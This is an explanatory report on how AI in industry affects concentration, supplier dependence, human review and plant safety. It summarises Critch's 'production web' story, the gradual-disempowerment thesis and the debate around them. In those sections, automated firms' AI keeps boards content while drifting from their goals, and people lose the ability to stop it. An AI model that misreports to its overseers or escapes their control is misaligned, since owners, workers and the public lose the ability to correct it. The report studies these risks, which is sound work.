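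The analogy depends heavily on how distributed the agents are. If 100 plants each had an agent that learned from that plant and was controlled by the plant's owner, the result might resemble a market. If all 100 rented the same two or three models, a developer who changed one model could change purchasing in dozens of plants at once. That developer would resemble Hayek's planner much more than any control-room supervisor would. Terziyan and colleagues themselves forecast that a collective superintelligence will eventually handle industry's problems, which is hard to describe as decentralised.

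Firms that use the same AI model can still make different decisions. Two carmakers could give one model different data, budgets and priorities, and it might then order different parts for each. The number of independent decision-makers therefore depends on who sets those priorities as well as on how many models there are. Much of the variety survives if each firm's managers set them, but probably not if firms accept the AI supplier's defaults.

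The analogy also puts some people in the wrong role. An oven operator who overrules a model because of an odd smell is the man on the spot, not a central planner, while the model may be following a pattern learned from hundreds of other ovens. Both people and AI can exercise control centrally or locally.

Hayek was also writing about people's aims. He described the task as making the best use of resources for ends whose importance only individuals know. A purchasing agent may know every price in the market without knowing whether the owner of a family firm would accept lower profits to keep a local supplier in business. Getting data faster does not solve this problem, so Hayek's argument gives at least one reason for people to stay involved even when a machine knows more.

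### From many firms to a few

Industries were growing more concentrated before AI could have had much effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of sales in American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the equivalent figure has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, with large increases in manufacturing. Studies they cite link rising concentration to spending on information technology, although mergers and other changes may also have contributed.

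AI could add to the trend because a trained model is expensive to build but cheap to copy. A firm with 40 plants can spread the cost of a fault-detecting model over all of them, while a firm with one plant cannot. McElheran and colleagues give this as a reason larger firms adopt AI earlier. They also estimate that, in firms using AI, the plants that did not use it had about 40% higher labour productivity. The size of that estimate should be treated with caution because the same method produced the 44% productivity loss among unprepared adopters. If plants do benefit from AI used elsewhere in their firm, large groups have an advantage that independent plants lack.

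The same research contains evidence against concentration, since younger plants and firms did better with AI than older ones. Goldfarb expects AI to give small firms abilities that only large ones could afford, such as detailed demand forecasts. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation task. If a five-person motor maker can plan as well as a company with a planning department, size becomes less of an advantage, although the small firm would still have to pay for tooling and testing.

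Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb replies that it could equally be radical decentralisation. The outcome would depend on how many such companies there were. A thousand of them competing to supply car parts would spread decisions widely, but one that replaced a thousand suppliers would concentrate those decisions in a single person. Each company would have one employee in both cases, so anyone tracking concentration should count independent firms and measure their shares of sales.

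### Dependence on AI suppliers

A small firm that competes by renting AI depends on a supplier. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI is following the pattern of personal computers and the internet, in which use spreads widely while production stays with a few companies. The argument is based on history, but Terziyan and colleagues cite figures that fit it. The cost of training the largest models was rising about 2.4-fold a year, which favours companies with huge budgets. Meanwhile, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024.

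*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that the OECD has found that markets for AI infrastructure can be highly concentrated, with high barriers to entry and high switching costs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has warned that control over the most general models, and partnerships between their developers and other firms, can shape competition among the businesses that use these models. Neither finding shows how dependent any particular manufacturer is on its AI suppliers.

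The number of suppliers can also change quickly. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, a 2023 column by the economist Daron Acemoglu, described a technology led by Google and Microsoft and suggested that language models may inherently require a high degree of centralisation. Anthropic and OpenAI now compete with Google to build the most advanced models, so buyers have more choice than the column implied. All three companies still need advanced chips and large data centres, which may have fewer suppliers.

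Having several suppliers protects a customer only if it can afford to switch. Suppose the door supplier pays $1 million a year for AI planning, and moving to a rival would incur a one-off cost of $1 million in testing, retraining and lost output. If the door supplier looks five years ahead, its current provider can charge up to $200,000 a year more than the rival before switching is worthwhile. A firm that keeps its data in a standard format and tests a second model every few months would lower its switching cost, which would limit how much extra its provider could charge.

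Open-weight models give manufacturers more independence. Their developers publish the trained model, so a manufacturer can run a copy on its own computers that nobody else can switch off. Goldfarb expects such models, along with competition between developers, to limit any one company's power. Open-weight models tend to be somewhat less capable than the best closed models, and the manufacturer has to maintain its own copy, but these drawbacks may be acceptable for routine scheduling.

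### When access is withdrawn

Suddenly losing access to an AI system is worse than overpaying for it. If the door supplier needs nine months to change systems but gets three months' notice, it has to manage for six months without one. A government can cut off access even if the AI supplier has done nothing wrong and wants to keep providing it.

Suppose a government barred an AI company from serving customers in a certain country, or barred military suppliers from using the company's models. A parts maker affected by the ban would have to replace its planning system, even though neither company wanted to end their contract.

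A ban on selling chips to the AI company would harm the parts maker more slowly and much less severely than an outage, because the existing model could keep running and only its improvements would be delayed. But if the company published open-weight models, the ban could also slow the development of new ones, which make manufacturers less dependent on other suppliers.

A company that hosts a model for its customers can also change the model's behaviour overnight without withdrawing it, unlike the maker of an ordinary lathe, who cannot change how it cuts once it is on the factory floor.

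This power can also protect people. Many citizens would welcome a provider's refusal to let customers use its model for mass surveillance. But the same power lets a provider change or withdraw a service for commercial reasons, and the operators of plants that depend on it may have no say.

### Control in one place, effects in another

Liu argues that AI-driven robots will separate the companies that control a system from the people who feel its effects. Older automation also involved many firms, but engineers built most machines for one task at one site, so an improvement at one factory rarely changed work at another. Newer robots increasingly use general models that developers can reuse at many sites. A cloud or model company could then influence what the robots can do and how hard they are to replace, while accidents, job losses and changes in the pace of work happen where the robots are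 used. Liu notes that these general systems are still largely at the research, pilot or early commercial stage.

The effects may be hard to see at first. When mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse, workers still pick, pack and deal with exceptions. Their job titles stay the same, so employment statistics don't change even if the robots now set the pace of work. Liu suggests measuring how long such effects take to become visible, how long public bodies then take to act, and how long any support takes to reach workers. A government could still be failing if it responds within a month to every deployment it knows about but knows about only a tenth of them.

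Concentration may also make it harder for governments to act. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research suggesting that concentrated industries lobby more effectively and that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites more closely than those of average citizens. Whether AI suppliers gain this kind of influence over industrial policy will depend partly on competition law.

Suppose an update to a navigation model makes the robots in 50 warehouses move faster, and injuries rise. The workers can complain to the company that runs their warehouse, but its managers may be unable to change the model, and the developer may never have heard of the warehouse. Unless a contract or a regulator gives the managers the right to refuse an update or return to the previous version, their only remaining control is to switch the robots off.

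## How competition could remove human review

A company can lose control when a supplier withdraws or changes a model, but it can also give up control itself, because checking an AI system's decisions takes time and money. Human review means that a person examines a decision before it takes effect, or soon afterwards, and can change it. A buyer at the door supplier might have time to review 40 of a purchasing agent's orders a day. If a rival lets its agent place 4,000 orders a day without review, and wins contracts by answering carmakers within minutes, the door supplier's managers may decide that the buyer's reviews make them too slow to compete. Several writers have argued that the same pressure, acting on every firm, could eventually remove people from production altogether.

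### The production web

The best-known version of this argument is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch, an AI researcher, posted online in March 2021. It runs as follows:

1. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them.
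2. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes even chief executives. Firms that hold back fall behind.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
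4. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most firms in the web have retired their human workers on generous terms.
5. Goods become cheap and plentiful. The firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. It is hard to bring a legal case, because competition law looks for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains.
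7. People finally realise that the firms' goals conflict with their own survival, but they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines can do without.

The first two steps are close to products that companies already sell or demonstrate, such as NVIDIA's agents for managing factories. The third is a much bigger jump because, in the car example, the mine, the steelworks and the motor firm would have to find enough business with other automated firms that they no longer depended on people buying cars.

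Critch also tells the story in other orders. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, and Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if different people lead or someone wanders off and comes back.

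In the production web, competition keeps automation going by rewarding whichever firm automates next. Critch therefore thinks correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not be enough, and that people would also need to reduce the pressure to produce and help firms cooperate. The three stories end the same way, but they don't show that this ending is likely, since the same person wrote them all. They better support the more modest claim that a rule aimed at one firm or one type of job could leave the overall trend unchanged.

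### Whose goals an automated firm serves

Readers who replied to the post objected that a firm could be just as automated and still serve its shareholders. It could trade with the same partners and produce as efficiently as any other firm in the web. Competition would force it to invest heavily, but would not determine what it did with the proceeds. If its owners needed clean water, a loyal firm would spend money on it. On this view, the firms in the story harm people because their AI has the wrong goals, and the remedy is to align each system with its owner.

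The critics also argued that staying loyal to its owners would put a firm only a little behind its competitors. Suppose one company reinvests 99% of its profits and another reinvests 95%. Each pays the rest to its owners and grows at a rate proportional to the share it reinvests. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so it is smaller but in no danger of disappearing.

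Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that boards would trade some of it away. At first an automated chief executive would meet the board regularly, and the directors would correct its course. The meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would increasingly tell it to act without consulting them. It might warn them that it would then serve them less well, but they would tell it to carry on because their rivals were doing the same. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none could arrange it.

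One critic answered that a system that keeps directors content while drifting away from what they want is a clear case of misalignment. Another pointed out that a few governments could force a slowdown, and would have good reason to if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of disaster. Critch still put the chance that this kind of race would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more.

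This dispute is partly about words, but it affects the remedy. Better alignment would help a board whose software drifts unnoticed. It would do much less for a board that understood the warning and went ahead anyway. That board would need an agreement with its competitors or a rule binding all of them. The objection also applies only to shareholders, since a firm could serve its owners perfectly while its operators, suppliers and neighbours lost all influence over it.

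### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from firms to the economy, culture and the state. They hypothesise that people could gradually lose influence over all three as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. They argue for this hypothesis but don't test it on data, and they also presented the work as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

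According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies serve people because firms need them as customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. People can use this dependence deliberately, by striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think its unintended influence matters more. For example, a town near a steelworks gets roads, schools and clinics partly because the steelworks needs healthy, educated staff. If AI does the work, that reason disappears, and people's incomes and spending may fall too.

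Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives for firms to reduce human review. The first is competitive pressure. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investment and suppliers, firms that insist on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive.

Second, copying a trained model costs less than hiring or training another skilled person, so investors prefer businesses that grow by adding software.

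The third is a gap in regulation. An employer has to pay a human planner at least the minimum wage, contribute to social security and follow safety rules, while few comparable costs apply to an AI planning agent. Some laws already limit AI's autonomy, so the claim that it operates in a "regulatory vacuum" is too strong, but taxes and employment costs do differ.

The fourth, "anticipatory disinvestment", can begin before AI can do the job well. If a steelworks expects AI to diagnose faults by 2032, it may stop training metallurgists in 2027, and young people may stop applying. By 2032 it would have too few metallurgists to manage without the AI, even if the forecast was wrong.

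Only the first of these directly removes review, but the other three reduce the number of people who could do it. The fourth is probably the most relevant to industry now, because it only requires managers to believe the forecasts.

### Richer but less influential, or simply poorer

One of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish is relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose output grows 20-fold, which ordinary statistics would record as a boom, while people's spending falls from 70% of output to 7%. People could buy twice as much as before, but 93% of production would serve other purposes, such as computing centres that automated firms build for one another.

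In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Automated firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes doubled but the prices of food, housing and heating tripled, they could buy a third less of them. Firms might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, although digital entertainment could remain cheap.

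Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he acknowledges is a set of rough notes, disputes the economic step. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a small number of owners and officials, while most other people lose influence. If alignment works, the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have honest AI advisers. They would also have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control themselves. Davidson adds that people would have time to study a gradual problem and respond to it.

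Kulveit answered that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that formal rights do not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. The example gives Kulveit's side only limited support, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and accounts of gradual change tend to leave out such conflict.

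In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the paper against the economist Tyler Cowen. He reads Cowen as assuming that people will control AI because they own it, and replies that owners will let their systems act autonomously because this is more efficient, even if the AI obeys every instruction. Rules requiring human oversight would be expensive, and firms in other countries could ignore them. Reviewers might also know that they were slower and less accurate than the AI, and that their employer would replace them if they kept objecting. A factory operator in that position has little reason to reject anything, so review could become ineffective while the job still existed.

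### How fast unreviewed firms could take over

The speed of such a change depends heavily on how much firms gain by dropping review. Suppose firms without human review produce 10% of an industry's output and grow faster than the others by *g* a year. The ratio of their output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and grows exponentially, so they reach half of the total after:

*t* = ln 9 / *g*

| Growth advantage per year | Share after 10 years | Years to reach half | Years to reach 90% |
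|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 11% | 220 | 439 |
| 5 percentage points | 15% | 44 | 88 |
| 20 percentage points | 45% | 11 | 22 |

Saving the reviewers' wages would probably give firms only a small growth advantage. Suppose the door supplier makes a profit of $5 million a year, reinvests all of it and grows by 5% a year. If it saves $1 million a year by dismissing the people who check its AI, it can reinvest a fifth more and might grow by 6%. With that one-point advantage, firms without human review would need two centuries to reach half of the industry. To grow 20 points faster, they would have to win many customers through speed or much better decisions. This is more plausible in online advertising, where firms make thousands of decisions a second, than in car parts, where tooling and testing take months and an hour's wait for approval hardly matters.

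The effect of competition also depends on whether review slows a firm's growth every year or sets the firm back only once. In the debate about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, defenders tended to assume a continuing disadvantage, while a critic expected a one-time loss. If dropping review raises a firm's output by 10% once and leaves its growth rate unchanged, unreviewed firms' share of total output rises from 10% to about 11% and stays there.

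The table assumes that no firm changes its policy, but boards copy one another. If firms responsible for a tenth of the remaining reviewed production dropped review each year, unreviewed firms would account for half of output in under six years, even if they grew no faster than reviewed ones. Imitation is therefore a quicker route to losing review than differences in growth, and it is the one Critch had in mind. It is also easier to reverse, because a firm that dropped review still exists and may still employ people who know how to do it.

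### When keeping people pays

Accidents can cancel the growth advantage of firms without human review. Suppose these firms start with 10% of output and grow 5 percentage points faster than reviewed firms in ordinary years, but each has a 5% chance a year of an error that a reviewer would have caught. If a firm loses 40% of its business after such an error, the group's average advantage falls to 3 points, and it takes 73 years to reach half of output instead of 44. If every such error bankrupts the firm, the advantage disappears. If the yearly chance of a bankrupting error is 8%, the group's share falls to under 3% in 44 years.

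Legal liability largely determines whether a firm bears the cost of the damage it causes. If a planning agent skips a maintenance check and a tank leaks solvent into a neighbour's factory, the firm may lose little unless the neighbour can sue. When firms are liable, insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly premium, which is harder for managers to ignore. Without insurance, managers can easily underestimate a 5% yearly risk of an error, because about 60% of firms would go ten years without one while saving money every quarter by removing human review.

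Customers can have a stronger effect by requiring human review. If carmakers that buy 60% of all door interiors insist that a named engineer approve every design change, suppliers without such engineers can win at most 40% of the market, however fast they work. Carmakers have a reason to insist because they pay much of the cost of a recall.

These forces favour human review only if the reviewers catch errors. A firm whose staff approve everything pays for review but has the same accidents as a rival without it. Automation bias weakens both the commercial case and the safety case for keeping human reviewers. A company that wants to defend human review to its shareholders needs to show how many mistakes its reviewers find.

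### Resistance and conflict

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the trend, while people watch passively as they lose their place. It argues that technological change has repeatedly provoked organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

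People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its measurable effects. Employees who blame AI for job losses may campaign against it even if a bad business decision caused the layoffs. If many people expect a future without human control, their expectation could provoke action that prevents it. Jedlička calls this kind of rupture a "social singularity", because society changes course in anticipation of very powerful AI, perhaps before anyone builds it.

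Countries are also likely to respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union may cushion job losses better because of its tradition of market regulation and social security, while the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how firms use AI. Early decisions can also last a long time, as Britain's 1846 choice of a standard railway gauge did. These differences make it less likely that industry worldwide will move to production without human review. A carmaker that sells in several regions might keep human approval everywhere because one large market requires it.

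Jedlička's criticism of the production web is fair, because people in that scenario object only when it is too late. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation but argue that these lose force as firms stop needing workers and use their wealth to influence politics. For example, a strike by the five operators of a chemical plant would lose nearly all its power once the plant could run without them. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while AI still depends on people, but that is also when the loss of control is hardest to see.

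The historical cases don't guarantee success either. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. The critique makes a smooth decline less plausible but doesn't show that people would regain control after a conflict.

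### Organisations that change slowly

Firms may also keep people involved in decisions for years simply because reorganising is hard. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

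A chemical works also has to satisfy insurers and inspectors when it changes how a process runs. The resulting delays give people time to notice problems, which supports Davidson's hope that they can respond as they go. The delays also cast doubt on the 20-point growth advantage, because a firm whose AI decides in a second may still wait months for a permit or a machine tool.

But human review is one of the delays that firms want to remove. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a comment on the same article, the business adviser Neely (2026) writes that approval chains and procurement rules now hold most organisations back more than the limits of AI do. Neely calls some of these rules "habit wearing a compliance badge" and urges managers to redesign them, but accepts that organisations which move fast often break controls they later wish they had kept. Slow procedures therefore protect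 human review only as long as managers tolerate the delay.

Kapoor and colleagues also want reform. They regard institutions as an important source of stability that must change to keep working. A plant could follow this approach by no longer requiring approval for small, reversible changes and giving reviewers more time for the rest. Competition might then improve review, a possibility that neither Critch's story nor Kulveit and colleagues' four incentives account for.

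### What users do with the power to approve

The most detailed evidence on whether people stop reviewing AI comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times in more than 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of unsupervised work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

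Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve its actions in advance. That can be sensible for software, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. It would be riskier in a plant, where people find it hard to keep watching a quiet display and a wrong valve setting may do damage before anyone steps in.

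Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in describing this shift as growing trust. In text reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic cautions that some users may merely be changing a default setting they never liked. It also concludes that people allow models less freedom than the models can handle. The longest runs grew smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that habit played a part as well as ability. The study did not test whether competition between employers contributed to the increase.

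When people do review each action, they rarely refuse. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93% for the agent's requests, and *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports 97% for single commands. Both figures come from Anthropic's data. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since the agent may have been right 97% of the time. Planting a few harmful requests and counting how many users reject would show whether they review carefully. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* contrasts these quick approvals with how users respond when the agent shows them a whole plan before starting. A factory could likewise ask a planner to examine one weekly schedule instead of 500 separate changes.

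People can let an AI system make some decisions without losing meaningful control. A manager who stops approving orders for printer paper, for example, has lost nothing important. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, argues that deference becomes disempowering when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that do not reflect their values. The study links such deference to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI come to serve values that people alone would not have chosen, but still outcompete others because they are more efficient.

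### Firms that kept, dropped or restored people

Most companies that use agents still seem to supervise them closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, and found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers made their agents reliable mainly through the design of the surrounding system. Agents have become much more capable since then, so these limits may already be looser. But the findings show that firms did not remove people as soon as the technology allowed it, even though the respondents build agents and are probably keener on them than the average factory manager.

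Some software teams are now giving the reviewer's job to another AI. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent. More generally, programmers are relying less on their own checks and more on evidence the agent supplies, such as automated tests and screenshots. A reviewer agent doesn't get tired, but it may share the first agent's mistakes, just as Kohli's nine judges shared mistakes. Using one also leaves open who decides what counts as passing.

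Trials of businesses run by AI are few and small. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an agent-testing company, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked for them. A second trial that year used newer models and did much better. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI "chief executive" supervising the agent helped little. Today's models are far stronger, so the early losses are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. But the second trial suggests that a business without human review may still need controls that slow it down.

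Other companies have brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept the assistant for most enquiries. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced calls, but the finance workers' union said calls were rising and took the dispute to a tribunal. Amazon gave people a larger role again in its process for changing software after its website failures of March 2026, as Roytburg reported.

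Customers, a union and a series of accidents each helped to reverse a decision, much as the calculations above and Jedlička's critique would suggest. None of these cases comes from a factory floor, and three companies are too few to show how often firms reverse such decisions. All three also noticed the problem within months or a few years, while people who knew the work were still easy to find. A steelworks that had stopped training metallurgists long before it noticed a problem might struggle to find them.

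## Safety systems, laws and tests of human oversight

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could bring people back once they noticed that service had got worse. Operators of a chemical works may not have time to correct a mistake, because an overheated tank can burst within minutes. Engineers at hazardous plants therefore separate control, which keeps the process where the company wants it, from protection, which acts when control has failed, so that preventing a disaster doesn't depend on a reviewer or any single controller.

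### Control and protection

For example, in a tank where two chemicals react and give off heat, the ordinary controller might adjust the cooling water to hold the mixture at 80°C. If the temperature reaches 95°C, an alarm sounds and an operator can open another cooling valve by hand. At 110°C, a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system that brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit, shuts off the supply of chemicals. If pressure still builds up, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, and the gas escapes to somewhere it can do less harm.

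The safety instrumented system has its own sensor, small computer and shut-off valve, so a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it. Its task is usually very simple, such as comparing one temperature with one limit. Engineers generally design the valve to close when it loses power, so a cut cable stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected.

They can also estimate how often such a system will fail. Suppose the shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years on average, and staff discover this only when they test it. If they test it yearly, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5). If they test it every five years, the figure rises to about 5%.

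Engineers combine such estimates in a layers-of-protection analysis. Suppose the ordinary control fails dangerously once every ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. An accident happens only if all four fail, so the expected number of accidents per year is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

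That is one accident per million years. The table shows how AI in the ordinary control could change it.

| Effect of the AI | Calculation | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | One per million years |
| Operators can no longer respond | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | One per 100,000 years |
| Operators cannot respond, and the AI's faults also disable the safety system | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | One per 1,000 years |
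| Operators cannot respond, but control faults are ten times rarer | 0.01 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | One per million years |

At one accident per 1,000 years per plant, an industry with 1,000 such plants would average one accident a year. More reliable control can make up for operators' loss of skill, as the last row shows, but it would make up for the loss of the safety system only if control faults became 1,000 times rarer.

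The AI could do serious damage even if it rarely disabled the safety system. If one control fault in 100 also defeated both the operator and the safety system, accidents would be about 11 times as frequent as in the first row, and nearly all of them would come from that 1% of faults. Assessments of AI in a hazardous plant should therefore establish whether it can reach the safety system before considering how accurate it is.

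The operator's figure also depends on the time available. Engineers commonly count on an operator's response only if the operator has at least about ten minutes to diagnose the problem and act. If an AI controller compensates for a fault until only two minutes remain, the operator's response can no longer be counted on, however skilled the operator is.

### Layers that failed together

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which is not always true in real plants. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, so the control room saw a steady level. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because staff had never fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people. The two devices failed for different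 technical reasons, but the same organisation's poor maintenance had left both unreliable.

In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. An error in their malicious software, which security researchers named Triton, triggered a shutdown, and staff discovered the attack. A physical key on each controller could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed it.

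Neither case involved AI, but both show that a safety system that looks separate in a drawing may not be separate in the plant. A company that gives an AI agent access to its engineering software should check whether that software can change the safety controllers' limits. If it can, locking the controllers with a key is far easier than proving that the agent will never change them.

### What the security agencies recommend

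The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, and gives detailed advice on keeping people in charge. It advises firms to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. It also states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property, and that AI does not change this.

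If an AI system only advises, its recommendations can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes, as an engineer's proposal would. A system that directly changes the control logic needs thresholds at which a person becomes involved. The agencies want plants to record the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff.

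CISA recommends deciding in advance how poor an AI's results may become before the plant returns to conventional control. It also recommends that staff add the AI's possible failures to their emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace it. This takes preparation because the AI may have been holding the reaction tank so close to its temperature limit that only the AI can control it. Staff then have to cool the tank to a temperature that is easier to control before they switch the AI off.

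CISA advises buyers negotiating contracts to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection, insist on being able to disable its AI features, and require the seller to report any sign that the AI may act improperly. It also prefers that the plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back into the plant. A maintenance model can work this way because it needs vibration readings but no control over equipment, whereas closed-loop control cannot because its output has to reach the valves.

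The guidance is voluntary. The agencies encourage plants to use tools that explain an AI's decisions, but they call it an open question whether such tools are good enough for operational technology.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Existing safety standards depend on engineers being able to specify what a safety function should do and check that it does so. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of reliability. Its 2010 edition advises against AI-based fault correction at every level except the lowest.

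*Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that engineers use only to develop one, and from AI elsewhere in the plant that could still affect safety indirectly. It also sorts AI by how well existing methods can establish its safety. Engineers could assess a small, fully understood model much like ordinary software, but existing methods may not be enough for a large, opaque one. The report describes methods but does not set requirements, which ISO and IEC have been working to provide in a further document, TS 22440.

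A learned safety function is hard to test for statistical reasons too. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100 emergencies, engineers need to see it handle about 300 without a failure. For one failure in 1,000, they need about 3,000. In the example, the ordinary control and the operator fail together only once a century, so engineers have to test the system on simulated emergencies. The results are valid only if the simulations resemble the emergencies that will occur at the plant.

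Testing a shut-off valve every year works because engineers know which faults to look for, such as rust or a broken spring. A model can pass the same test every year and still fail in a situation the test does not include. Many plants could avoid this problem by using AI to run the process and a simple conventional system to protect it. The last automatic barrier would then remain in place even if the AI were hard to explain.

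CISA notes that current international AI standards deal mostly with office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industry. A factory can therefore buy an AI product that meets a respected security standard without any evidence that the product is safe to connect to a furnace.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed law, but its main rules on AI in industry do not apply yet. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, which the Act defines as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

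Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new regulation that came into force on 27 July and postponed them. A table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for critical infrastructure and lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Freshfields, the technical standards companies need to show compliance would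 not have been ready in time.

The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to when those standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Companies now know when they have to comply, but if work on the standards is late again, they could reach the deadline without adequate ones. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

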